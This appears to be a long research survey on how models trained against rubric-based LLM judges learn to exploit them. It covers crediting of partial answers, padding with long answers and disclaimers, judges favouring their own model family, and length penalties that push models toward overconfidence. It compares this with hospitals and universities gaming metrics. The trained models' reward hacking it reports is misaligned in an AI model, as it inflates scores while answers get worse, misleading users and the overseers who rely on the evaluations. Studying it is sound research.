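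Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10 percent of all medical criteria, compared with 5 percent for the strong judge. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how the judge will perform once a model has trained against it, because training reinforces answers that exploit the judge's blind spots.

### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four runs in which the judge credited a criterion that the answer hadn't met. They had GPT-5.4 explain each error, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. Nearly all fell into three groups of similar size. As an example, one criterion in the medical rubrics requires an answer to say that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The last column gives invented answers that would pass if the judge made the corresponding error.

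| Error | Share of wrong credits | Answer that would wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass. (It leaves out the dilution.) |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Mild anemia is common in pregnancy, so doctors check iron levels. |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | The body makes more blood during pregnancy. |

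A hasty judge might accept all three answers because they are true and on topic, but none of them contains the explanation a reader might need.

The judge's most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to accept one required element when the criterion asked for two. It did this despite instructions to mark a criterion as unmet if any part was missing, so stricter wording alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones might prevent some of these errors, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test that.

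The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model produced more and more answers of the kinds that both judges already misjudged, without needing a new trick.

### A signal for when to stop training

Measuring the exploitation rate is expensive because three leading models have to grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a cheaper warning sign, which they call the self-internalization gap, in the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to its own words.

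To measure it, the researchers put the rubric into the model's instructions and have the model write answers. They then calculate how probable the model finds each of these answers with the rubric in front of it, and how probable it finds the same answer when it sees only the question. The gap is the difference between the two average log-probabilities per token:

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{question only}} - \ell_{\text{question and rubric}}$$

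If the averages are −1.0 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.4. If training teaches the model to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the first average might rise to −0.75, shrinking the gap to −0.15. A gap that stops shrinking suggests the model is no longer learning what the rubric requires, even if its training score is still rising.

The method depends on the model writing good answers when it has the rubric in its instructions, and it did. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when given the criteria this way, while training never raised its score above 0.38 without them. A developer who knows the criteria can raise the score far more by putting them in the instructions than by this kind of training.

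With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training and then held steady or widened. With the strong judge, it kept shrinking to the end. In every run, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's own score kept rising until the last checkpoints. Among the three model sizes trained on medicine with the weak judge, stopping at the signal would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for training to the end. The signal takes little compute and doesn't require judgments from other models, but it can't fix a poor judge.

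### Planted errors in research reports

Research reports are harder to judge than short medical answers because they are longer and depend on outside sources. Researchers can test a judge by damaging a report in a known way and checking whether the report's score drops. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li et al., 2026) used this method to test DeepResearch Bench's quality score, RACE, and its citation score, FACT.

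The researchers wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false in each pair, and gave every false claim a real web page that supported it. One false claim was that drivers should change their oil every 3,000 miles, a rule that modern engines have made obsolete. They then replaced more and more of the true claims with false ones. The FACT score stayed the same even when every claim was false, because each cited page supported its claim.

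RACE similarly overrated outdated reports. For each of 20 questions on fast-changing subjects, an agent wrote one report with current information and two with searches cut off at earlier dates.

| Latest information available to the agent | RACE, comprehensiveness | RACE, insight | *DREAM* checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 79.4 |
| January 2025 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 44.8 |
| January 2024 | 44.8 | 41.7 | 22.3 |

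One question was about the current pope and his policies. Leo XIV became pope in May 2025, so an agent limited to information from January 2024 could not name him. RACE still gave that agent's report 55.8 for comprehensiveness and the up-to-date report 48.3. For a question on the legal status of TikTok in the United States, one RACE criterion was whether the report gave the deadline for selling the company's American business. A report could appear to meet this criterion by giving a deadline that had since changed.

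Before it sees a report, the judge in *DREAM* researches the question on the web and writes a checklist of current facts, such as the exact TikTok deadline. It checks factual claims separately by searching for evidence for and against them, and the accuracy scores it gave fell steadily as the researchers added false claims. In another test, they planted circular arguments and unsupported causal claims in reports on ten questions. The typical damaged report lost 40 percent of its reasoning score in *DREAM* but only 9 percent of its RACE score, and RACE rated several damaged reports above the sound ones.

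Ben Avraham and colleagues designed both the tests and the system that did well on them, and the samples were small. A checklist of recent facts also penalizes an old report almost by definition. The results for RACE and FACT are more convincing than the exact margins in *DREAM*'s favor, because a false or outdated report should lose points under any reasonable measure of quality.

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 472 pairs. Each pair was an agent's work and a copy in which a model had planted one error, such as missing evidence or a misread search result. The pairs covered the agents' reasoning, tool use and final reports. Two annotators confirmed that the copy contained the error and the original did not. A judge passed only if it scored the original higher.

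When judges graded the complete work, the best pass rates were 45.7 percent for errors in reasoning, 54.5 percent for errors in tool use and 47.5 percent for errors in reports. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, passed 46.5 percent of the time on reports. These results are better than guessing, because a tie counted as a failure. A judge that rates reports in whole points may give a long report the same rating with or without one small error. When that happens, training does not discourage the agent from making such errors.

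The judges did better when they graded one passage at a time. When they graded reports with a rubric, GPT-5.4 improved from 38.0 to 55.3 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5 to 56.9 percent. But a judge may need the whole report to detect that the report has drifted off the subject.

Many developers also use judges to choose the best of several drafts. The judges in *Time to REFLECT* were less reliable at this than at grading single pairs, especially when they had to follow the agent's steps. Each extra draft also increases the chance that the judge will overrate one.

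### Comparing reports and scoring them singly

Judges can tell two complete reports apart more easily than they can notice one planted error. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) assembled 331 groups of two, three or four reports on the same question. Reports in a group were similar in length, so a judge could not succeed by choosing the longest. GPT-4.1 picked the better of two reports 92 percent of the time. The best model put four reports in the right order only 61 percent of the time.

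When the judges scored each report separately, their accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 25 points, with DeepSeek-V3 dropping from 80 to 51 percent. They gave most reports a score of 80 or 85, so many reports of different quality tied. This helps explain the low results in *Time to REFLECT*, where judges also scored the original and the damaged copy separately. It also supports Du and colleagues' decision to have RACE grade each report beside a reference. However, when judges compared reports, changing the order in which they saw them shifted their accuracy by as much as 7 points.

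Model judges helped produce the correct answers in this test. Liu and colleagues took the answers from the scoring systems of two existing benchmarks, one of which was RACE with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge. PhD students and graduates then removed the cases in which they completely disagreed. A model could therefore do well by favoring the same qualities as the original judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, had the highest overall score.

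In 63.5 percent of the 52 mistakes the researchers examined, the judge had graded on qualities that the rubric did not emphasize. This is partly because the judges had not seen the rubrics in this test. Other mistakes would probably persist even with a rubric. Some judges marked true but recent facts as invented, and some overlooked missing or fictional references in reports full of precise numbers.

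Comparisons with human experts avoid this circularity. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes a user who wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst without knowing which way the molecule would face. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on general points about simulation software. It spent only a few sentences on the direction of the field and did not answer the user's question. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

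Rubrics helped the judges agree with the experts, but how much depended on the type of document. With a rubric, average agreement across eight judge setups rose from 55 to 71 percent on plain-text research reports from DeepResearch Bench, but only from 42 to 48 percent on a set of 640 realistic documents with tables and figures. Chen and colleagues used a strict test of agreement, in which a judge also had to recognize when the experts considered two reports equally good.

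### Judges that favor their own family

Language models tend to give higher scores to their own answers and to those of related models. This gives a company an advantage over its rivals if its model is the judge. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Experts wrote the criteria and decided whether answers from OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1 met them.

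A judge's bias for each of the three models is the share of criteria it marks as met minus the share that the experts mark as met. The bias index is the highest of these figures minus the lowest. If a judge overrates o3 by 6 percentage points, Grok 4 by 2 and R1 by 1, its bias index is 6 − 1, or 5 points. A judge that overrated all three by 6 points would have an index of 0 and would rank the models fairly, but a model could still exploit the judge's leniency in training.

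When Wang, Jung and colleagues had the judges reason more, most agreed more closely with the experts overall but became more biased, generally in favor of o3. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning may strengthen a model's preference for its own family. They also describe methods that kept the bias between the three models to 1 point or less, so a benchmark's organizers can partly correct the problem if they have expert verdicts to measure it against.

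They criticize RACE because Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote both its criteria and its reference reports, and no expert checked the criteria. As evidence of bias, they cite Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores of more than 48.5 on all four of RACE's dimensions, which they describe as over 97 percent of the maximum. They take the maximum to be 50, but 50 is the score for matching the reference, so a score just below it would be expected when the reference comes from the same model family.

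The arrangement still calls for caution because Google's models supplied the criteria, the reference and the original judge. An agent whose reports fit those models' idea of a good report could gain at all three points. Du and colleagues report 71 percent agreement with human experts, which suggests that the rankings were not arbitrary, but an average over many comparisons can hide a modest advantage for one company. The organizers replaced the judge in May 2026, which removed one possible source of that advantage but left the criteria and the reference.

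### What stronger judges and mixed panels can do

In medicine, a stronger judge reduced the exploitation rate at the end of training from 65 percent to about 20 percent. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared their models with human experts on a separate set of medical answers, the strong judge had a macro F1 of 80.2 out of 100, and the three panel members had 79.7, 80.6 and 80.9. None of the panel members was clearly more accurate than the strong judge, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been right.

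A mixed panel can offset the preferences of any one company's model, but it helps less with mistakes that its members share. If three judges each wrongly credited 10 percent of criteria, all three would be wrong together on only 0.1 percent if their mistakes were independent, but on 10 percent if they always made the same mistakes. Each member of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 percent of criteria. Yet requiring all three to reject a criterion gave a macro F1 of 80.5 against the medical experts, no better than the panel's best member alone. This suggests that the judges' mistakes overlap, although some of their disagreement with the experts may come from the experts' own inconsistency.

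Letting a judge search the web addresses a different weakness. Judges limited to the report and their own memory can't reliably recognize a deadline that changed last month, however many of them there are. But searching makes grading slower and more expensive, and the judge may find the same unreliable pages as the agent. Even a judge without these faults could enforce only what the rubric contains, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that training against an incomplete rubric can make answers worse.

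Cost matters most in training. DeepResearch Bench needs a judge for 100 reports per agent, but the medical training run needed verdicts on about a million answers, because the model went through 12,519 questions five times and wrote 16 answers to each question every time. Developers who cannot afford a panel for all of them can use one strong judge for training and have the panel grade a small sample at regular intervals. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel graded answers to only 300 questions at each checkpoint, which was enough to show that the weak judge's scores had stopped reflecting real progress.

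## Serving the listed criteria at the expense of the rest

A hospital's care can get worse when staff work harder on what the rubric lists and neglect something important that it omits. This can happen even if the hospital reports true figures, counts every patient and satisfies an accurate judge. Neither an audit nor a better judge would reveal the harm, because the rubric is incomplete.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, a bonus for measured work draws time away from unmeasured work, but that isn't always a loss. If nurses treat infections sooner and finish their paperwork later, the hospital has set sensible priorities because patients are better off. The change is gaming if patients lose at least as much as they gain. To find out, someone has to measure both and weigh them as the patients would. Readers of a research report may weigh gains and losses differently. A specialist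 may want the report to cover everything, while a manager with ten minutes may prefer two accurate pages.

### Antibiotics within four hours

Some evidence supported a rule that American hospitals should give pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours of arrival. A study of nearly 14,000 Medicare patients found that, among those who had not taken antibiotics before coming to hospital, 11.6 percent of those treated within four hours died within 30 days of admission, compared with 12.7 percent of the others, according to Today’s Hospitalist's *The case for faster treatment for community acquired pneumonia*. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to early or late treatment. Doctors may be slower to treat patients with unusual symptoms, who may also be more likely to die for other reasons. *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria* notes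 that there is little evidence for any specific time limit.

In 2004, Medicare shortened its standard for how soon pneumonia patients should receive their first antibiotic from eight hours to four, according to NEJM Clinician. A hospital's published score was the share of adults discharged with a pneumonia diagnosis who had received that antibiotic in time. The score excluded patients who received antibiotics for pneumonia but turned out not to have it.

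A doctor who was unsure whether a patient had pneumonia or heart failure therefore had a reason to give antibiotics first and investigate later. Suppose 100 patients arrive with a cough and shortness of breath, and 20 of them have pneumonia. Doctors can recognize 12 of these cases within four hours, but the other eight need more tests. If the doctors wait for a firm diagnosis, the hospital scores 60 percent. If they give all 100 patients antibiotics on arrival, it scores 100 percent, but 80 patients take a drug they don't need.

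In *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007) compared 518 patients admitted to one hospital with a pneumonia diagnosis before and after the four-hour recommendation.

| | January–June 2003 | January–June 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Received antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| Had no abnormality on the chest X-ray | 20.6% | 28.5% |
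| Still had a diagnosis of pneumonia at the end | 75.9% | 58.9% |
| Average number of antibiotics per patient | 1.39 | 1.66 |

The hospital met the time limit more often, but its first diagnosis was also wrong more often. The patients were about equally sick in both periods, and their death rates did not differ significantly. *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) compared admissions at another hospital under the eight-hour and four-hour standards. Doctors were 39 percent more likely to misdiagnose pneumonia under the four-hour standard, according to American Medical News (2008). The same news article said researchers had linked a severe outbreak of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, at a small rural hospital to excessive antibiotic use encouraged by the measure.

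National data do not show the same pattern. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) examined 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10 percent of these visits before hospitals' scores became public and 11 percent afterward. They gave antibiotics in 34 percent before and 35 percent afterward. Neither difference was statistically significant.

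The study also found that patients with respiratory symptoms waited an average of 38 minutes to see a doctor in the highest-scoring fifth of hospitals, compared with 66 minutes in the lowest-scoring fifth. The gap was almost the same for patients with other complaints, so the high-scoring hospitals were not making them wait longer to help pneumonia patients. Seeing everyone sooner is good care, and it raises the score without requiring doctors to guess at diagnoses.

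The national survey is better evidence of how common the harm was. The studies of single hospitals had no comparison group, and researchers may be more likely to write about a hospital where something went wrong. But the national survey did not record whether diagnoses were correct. If doctors wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in more patients and missed it in as many others, the overall rate would stay the same. The survey also covered only the first two years of publication and could not identify hospitals whose pay depended on the score. In an earlier study of hospitals with such payments, those with higher scores gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure, asthma or chronic lung disease. The rule probably caused overtreatment at some hospitals, perhaps where the pressure was strongest, without changing practice much nationwide.

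According to *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (2008), the Joint Commission and the National Quality Forum, which endorses health care measures, revised the rule in response to critics who argued that it pressed doctors to prescribe antibiotics before they could be sure of the diagnosis. The two organizations extended the limit to six hours and excluded cases in which the diagnosis was uncertain. The Infectious Diseases Society of America dropped the time limit from its guidelines and recommended only that patients receive their first dose in the emergency department.

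The longer limit did not restore diagnostic accuracy at the hospital that Kanwar and colleagues had studied. In *Time to Antibiotics for Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Daas, Sanchez and colleagues (2012) added patients from 2008, when the six-hour limit applied. The share who received antibiotics within six hours rose from 80.4 percent in 2005 to 90.6 percent in 2008. The share of pneumonia diagnoses that were confirmed had fallen from 75.5 percent in 2003 to 60.1 percent in 2005, and recovered only to 64.3 percent in 2008. The number of antibiotics per patient remained high. Doctors may have kept the habits they formed under the stricter rule. They also still had a deadline, and the score still did not count patients who received unnecessary antibiotics.

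A hospital could count those patients directly. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* found that 12.0 percent of 17,290 adults treated for pneumonia in 48 Michigan hospitals were inappropriately diagnosed. Publishing this rate beside the time to treatment would make it harder for a hospital to gain from giving everyone antibiotics, though reviewing charts takes more work than checking a time.

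### Clemson's class sizes and Northeastern's climb

In 2001, Clemson University in South Carolina set out to reach the top 20 public universities in the U.S. News ranking. It rose from 38th to 22nd by 2008. Catherine Watt, the administrator who spoke about Clemson's reputation survey at a 2009 conference, also explained how the university had managed its class sizes. U.S. News rewarded classes with fewer than 20 students and penalized those with 50 or more. Clemson tried to reduce classes of 20 to 25 students to 18 or 19, but it let a class of 55 grow to 70 because the penalty didn't increase with class size above 50.

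The following invented example has 143 students in five classes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students in each of four smaller classes | 22 | 19 |
| Students in the lecture | 55 | 67 |
| Share of classes with under 20 students | 0% | 80% |
| Average class size from a student's point of view | 34.7 | 41.5 |

The last row averages over students instead of classes, so the lecture counts 67 times. The college has hired nobody, and its average student is now in a larger class. The 76 students in the smaller classes have three fewer classmates each, which they may hardly notice. The other 67 are in a more crowded lecture, and 12 of them would previously have been in a small class. If the college had hired a teacher and split the lecture in two, the students would have gained. Clemson also spent money on other changes, including higher faculty pay, so rearranging classes does not explain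 its whole rise.

Clemson also largely stopped admitting students from outside the top third of their high school classes, which raised its scores for the students it admitted. Those students may have benefited from better-prepared classmates, but the change did not improve the teaching, and some applicants lost the chance to attend.

Northeastern University in Boston rose much further, from 162nd among national universities in 1996 to 98th in 2006 and 49th in 2013. Richard Freeland, its president from 1996 to 2006, made entering the top 100 a central goal. He later told *Boston* magazine that the university had lowered the limit on many classes to 19 students to get credit for having fewer than 20. As at Clemson, whether this helped students depends on where the displaced students went. If Northeastern added sections, everyone had a slightly smaller class.

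Northeastern also began accepting the Common Application, a form that students can send to many colleges at once. This made applying easier and helped some students find a place. It also brought in more applications, which lowered the university's acceptance rate. U.S. News then treated a low rate as a sign of quality, although the change did nothing for students already enrolled.

The strongest case for real improvement is Northeastern's effort to keep students until they graduated. It built dormitories, partly because students who live on campus are more likely to stay enrolled. Students benefit from finishing a degree instead of dropping out. But Northeastern was also admitting students with stronger records, who were more likely to graduate anywhere. A fair test would compare its graduation rate with the rate expected for students with the same records, much as New York compares the number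 of deaths among a surgeon's patients with the expected number.

The ranking did not measure what students learned at either university, so a rise in rank cannot show whether teaching improved. When U.S. News removed class size from its formula in 2023, it ended the reward for limiting classes to 19 students, but also the reward for hiring more teachers to make classes smaller.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

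In their second experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem in a language model. They had their panel of three leading models compare the untrained model's answers with those of the model they had trained on medical questions with the strong judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions, but without them it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent.

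In the comparison without rubrics, the judges used a scale of 1 to 7 to rate five qualities and give an overall score. They saw each pair of answers in both orders to cancel out any preference for the one that came first.

| Average rating without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
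| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges gave the trained model a lower overall score on average. The same judges gave opposite results with and without the rubrics, so better judges alone would not have solved the problem. Judge quality still mattered. Training with the weak judge lowered the overall rating about twice as much in medicine, and five times as much in science, as training with the strong judge. The science model trained with the strong judge did best, but its answers still won only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without the rubric.

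The judges without the rubric still had some scoring criteria, because their instructions told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A judge with different instructions might have valued completeness more and preferred the trained model. Mahmoud and colleagues also did not ask doctors to compare the two models' answers. The result is strong evidence that the answers became longer and less accurate, but weaker evidence that patients or doctors would have found them worse overall.

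### Why merits are easier to list than faults

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics reward. An answer meets a presence criterion by including something, such as a fact, a caveat or a heading, and an absence criterion by avoiding something, such as an error or an invented detail. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 questions. Presence criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight, absence criteria carried 8.6 percent, and criteria that fit neither group carried the rest.

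Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for each of nine facts and 10 points for having no medical errors. An answer with four of the facts and no errors scores 50 out of 100, while one with eight of the facts and a dangerous error scores 80. Further errors don't lower the score, because the first one already lost the 10 points.

Rubric writers can list merits by working from a good answer or a textbook. The expert articles behind *DeepResearch Bench II*, for example, show what a good report contains but not the mistakes other writers might make. No list of faults can be complete, because an answer can be false, misleading or irrelevant in countless ways. Rubric writers can list the faults they find in earlier answers, but training may produce new ones.

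Absence criteria are also harder to judge. A judge can decide whether an answer says that plasma volume rises in pregnancy just by looking for the statement, but it has to check every claim against what is known to decide whether the answer is free of errors.

During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the weighted share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Scores for safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, probably because the model can add much the same advice to see a doctor to almost any answer. The model met a criterion against unwanted content, such as invented rules about who qualifies for a treatment, less often than before.

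The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to meet more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one), but length had no link with meeting absence criteria. Answers that met more presence criteria also contained more false claims, although the share of claims that were false was no higher. For example, if one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims has one false claim on average, and an answer with 28 has nearly three.

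HealthBench, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as a held-out measure, partly shares this weakness, because presence criteria hold 76.1 percent of its weight. While the model's HealthBench score rose, the panel's overall rating of its answers, made without the rubric, fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The higher score is therefore weaker evidence of real improvement than it seemed in the first experiment. The panel's rating fell much less than it did on the training rubrics' own test questions, as one would expect if absence criteria help, but the questions also differed in other ways.

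Mahmoud and colleagues say they have not proved that the imbalance caused the decline. They could test this by retraining the model with more weight on absence criteria, or with added criteria against particular faults, but they did neither. The model was also small and had no web access, so it may have invented facts when it ran out of real ones. A research agent that can look up facts may lose less accuracy as it covers more, although its reports could still become harder to use.

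### Why long reports score well

Research agents have more room to add material than a model with a 2,000-token limit. *DeepResearch Bench II* grades a report on about 71 equally weighted criteria. If an extra section has a one-in-five chance of meeting each of five criteria that the report would otherwise miss, it meets one of them on average, which raises the score by about 1.4 percentage points. If no criterion penalizes padding, the section's only drawback for the agent is the extra computing time, but the reader has to read it even if it contains nothing useful.

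The research plans in Goel and colleagues' study grew longer in this way until the researchers set a word limit. However, two comparisons of finished research reports found little link between length and score.

In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 50 tasks that ask for expert reports. A model judge scored each of the 800 reports on 101 criteria, covering areas such as reasoning, structure and style. The correlation between word count and average quality score was −0.02, or 0.10 using ranks. Within individual tasks, the correlation was between −0.2 and 0.2 on 36 of the 50, so the overall result did not come from long reports doing well on some tasks and badly on others.

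This finding leaves out the part of *DEER* that checks sources, where quantity earns points directly. A report with 46 valid claims gets 4 points out of 10 for its amount of information, one with 91 gets 7, and one with 136 or more gets 10. Similar scales apply to the number of citations and sources. Claims that need outside evidence count only if a cited source supports them, so an agent can't earn these points by inventing facts, but it can earn them with accurate facts the reader didn't need. Sentences that repeat the report's own content also count, although they lower a separate score for the share of claims that have outside evidence.

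*Caesar* (Liang, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2026) presents an agent for creative research tasks and examines whether it won its comparisons by writing more. Across all the agents tested, longer answers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.47. Much of this came from comparing dedicated research agents with ordinary chatbots that had web search, since the research agents both wrote longer answers and scored higher. Among the research agents alone, the correlation was −0.13.

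That figure comes from only five tasks and four research agents, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Liang and colleagues have better evidence from a test that limited every agent to 450 words. Their agent still scored 25.1 out of 30, compared with 20.4 for the runner-up. Human raters who compared summaries of similar length preferred its summaries to those of Google's research agent in 63 of 112 cases, a margin that could easily be chance.

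These results are compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' finding because the reports in *DEER* came from systems that nobody had trained on its criteria. Length and score may be unrelated among such reports but become linked once developers train an agent to raise the score. A direct test would be to add accurate but unnecessary paragraphs to a report and have the judge grade it again. A higher score would show that padding can raise scores, regardless of the correlation among existing reports.

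### Penalties for length

A benchmark can subtract points for length, as in the adjusted HealthBench Professional score for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the effect depends heavily on the size of the penalty. In Mahmoud and colleagues' results, the model's score on the original HealthBench rose by 0.096 while its average answer grew by 1,377 characters, a gain of about 0.07 per 1,000 extra characters. A penalty of 0.035 per 1,000 characters would remove half the gain, and 0.07 would remove all of it. Whoever sets the penalty decides how much extra detail is worth, and could base that decision on which answers doctors or patients prefer.

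A length penalty discourages useful warnings as much as repeated sentences. A fixed limit has the same fault, and it also lets the model pad any answer that needs fewer words than the limit. An absence criterion against padding targets the problem more directly, but the judge may fail to recognize padding, as Goel and colleagues' judge did.

Penalizing one fault can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Its reward came from a separate model that had learned to predict which answers people prefer. They then subtracted a penalty for length:

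$$\text{reward} = R - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

Here *R* is the score from the preference model and *λ* sets the size of the length penalty. With *λ* at 8, cutting an answer from 300 to 200 tokens raises the reward by 8 points if *R* stays the same. The model was trained four times at each of three *λ* values, 0, 4 and 8.

The penalty made the answers shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers and got fewer general-knowledge questions right when it had to answer in its own words. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes, not the training itself.

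A preference model may favor several superficial features, such as length and a confident tone. If a penalty cancels the reward for one of them, training pushes the model being trained toward the others, an effect Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Shortening an answer may also make it sound more confident, because it can remove words such as "probably" and explanations of doubt.

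Developers can easily miss the problem. They often check a correction like this on a fixed set of existing answers, to see whether the corrected reward still favors long ones. The correction passes because they designed it to remove that preference. But training produces answers unlike those in the set, and the new bias may appear only in the new answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or makes the answers worse, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to show that its correction worked.

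The experiment used a preference model and short answers. The proof also covers rubric-based rewards, but it does not show how often a penalty would cause this problem in a research agent. Shortening a report might remove repetition or the sentences that explain why two sources disagree.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two different models against the corrected reward and then examining their answers. Developers should check correctness, the usual score, and changes in length, confidence and flattery. For a research agent, they could also count false claims, unsupported citations and missing caveats in reports written before and after the penalty. Some of these counts should be per report and others per 1,000 words, since a shorter report will usually contain fewer errors even if the agent has become less careful.

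## Sums, thresholds and vetoes: how criteria become one score

Even if a rubric lists everything that matters and the judge makes no mistakes, the score depends on aggregation, the rule that turns separate verdicts into one number. A rubric for advice to a patient with chest pain might have three equally weighted criteria: the answer sends the patient to hospital, lists possible causes and recommends rest. An answer that meets all but the first scores 67 percent under a weighted sum. With a pass mark of 60 percent, it passes, just as a perfect answer does. If the three criteria form an all-or-nothing group, it scores zero.

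Each rule can be gamed in a different way. A weighted sum encourages people and models to meet the easiest criteria. A pass mark encourages them to work on cases that fall just short of it, since improving any other case changes nothing. All-or-nothing groups of criteria encourage them to finish the groups that are nearly complete and give up on those that look out of reach.

### A medical model trained on a weighted sum

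Most rubric training uses a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with about 30 criteria each. It reports two scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each question, the same kind of checklist as in training. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench Consensus, a set of physician-written criteria that training did not use. One criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

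Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One of these is that the referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the average physician's 0.65. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a fall of 8 points instead of 28, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Two judges also compared answers without a rubric. Among the medical pairs where they reached a consistent decision, they preferred the untrained model in 66 and 94 percent.

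### Why a sum rewards the cheapest criteria

If *p* is the probability that an answer meets a criterion, *w* is the criterion's weight and *W* is the total weight, the expected score under a weighted sum is

$$E[S] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{W}$$

Raising the probability of meeting a criterion by 0.1 therefore adds 0.1 × *w*/*W* to the expected score, however difficult the criterion is and whatever else the answer contains. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria worth 10 points each. Training might raise the chance of a correct decision about emergency care from 40 to 45 percent, or the chance of a reminder to drink fluids from 20 to 90 percent. The better decision adds 0.05 × 10/200, or 0.25 percentage points, while the reminder adds 3.5. If the emergency criterion had triple the weight, the gains would be 0.7 and 3.2 percentage points.

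The researchers checked this incentive before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore gain about 6 points by adding a medical term and losing its most important sentence. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so the small changes may be noise, but the 7.3-point increase is not.

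Changing the weights did not help in training either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and penalized needless tests, but appropriateness still ended at 25.3. Halving the maximum answer length made answers 42 percent shorter, but appropriateness still ended at 27.1, so length alone does not explain the decline.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria can also contribute unequally to a sum when a judge gives graded scores. A judge might give 0.9 for meeting a clear-cut criterion and 0.1 for missing it, but 0.6 and 0.4 for a vaguer one. Meeting the clear-cut criterion then adds 0.8 to the score and meeting the vaguer one adds 0.2, even though the judge can tell good answers from bad on both.

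### Criteria that count only together

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each question's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, a sentence naming a condition that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. Without the failure clauses, the score is

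$$S = \frac{\sum_k W_k\,g_k}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad g_k = \prod_{i \in k} q_i$$

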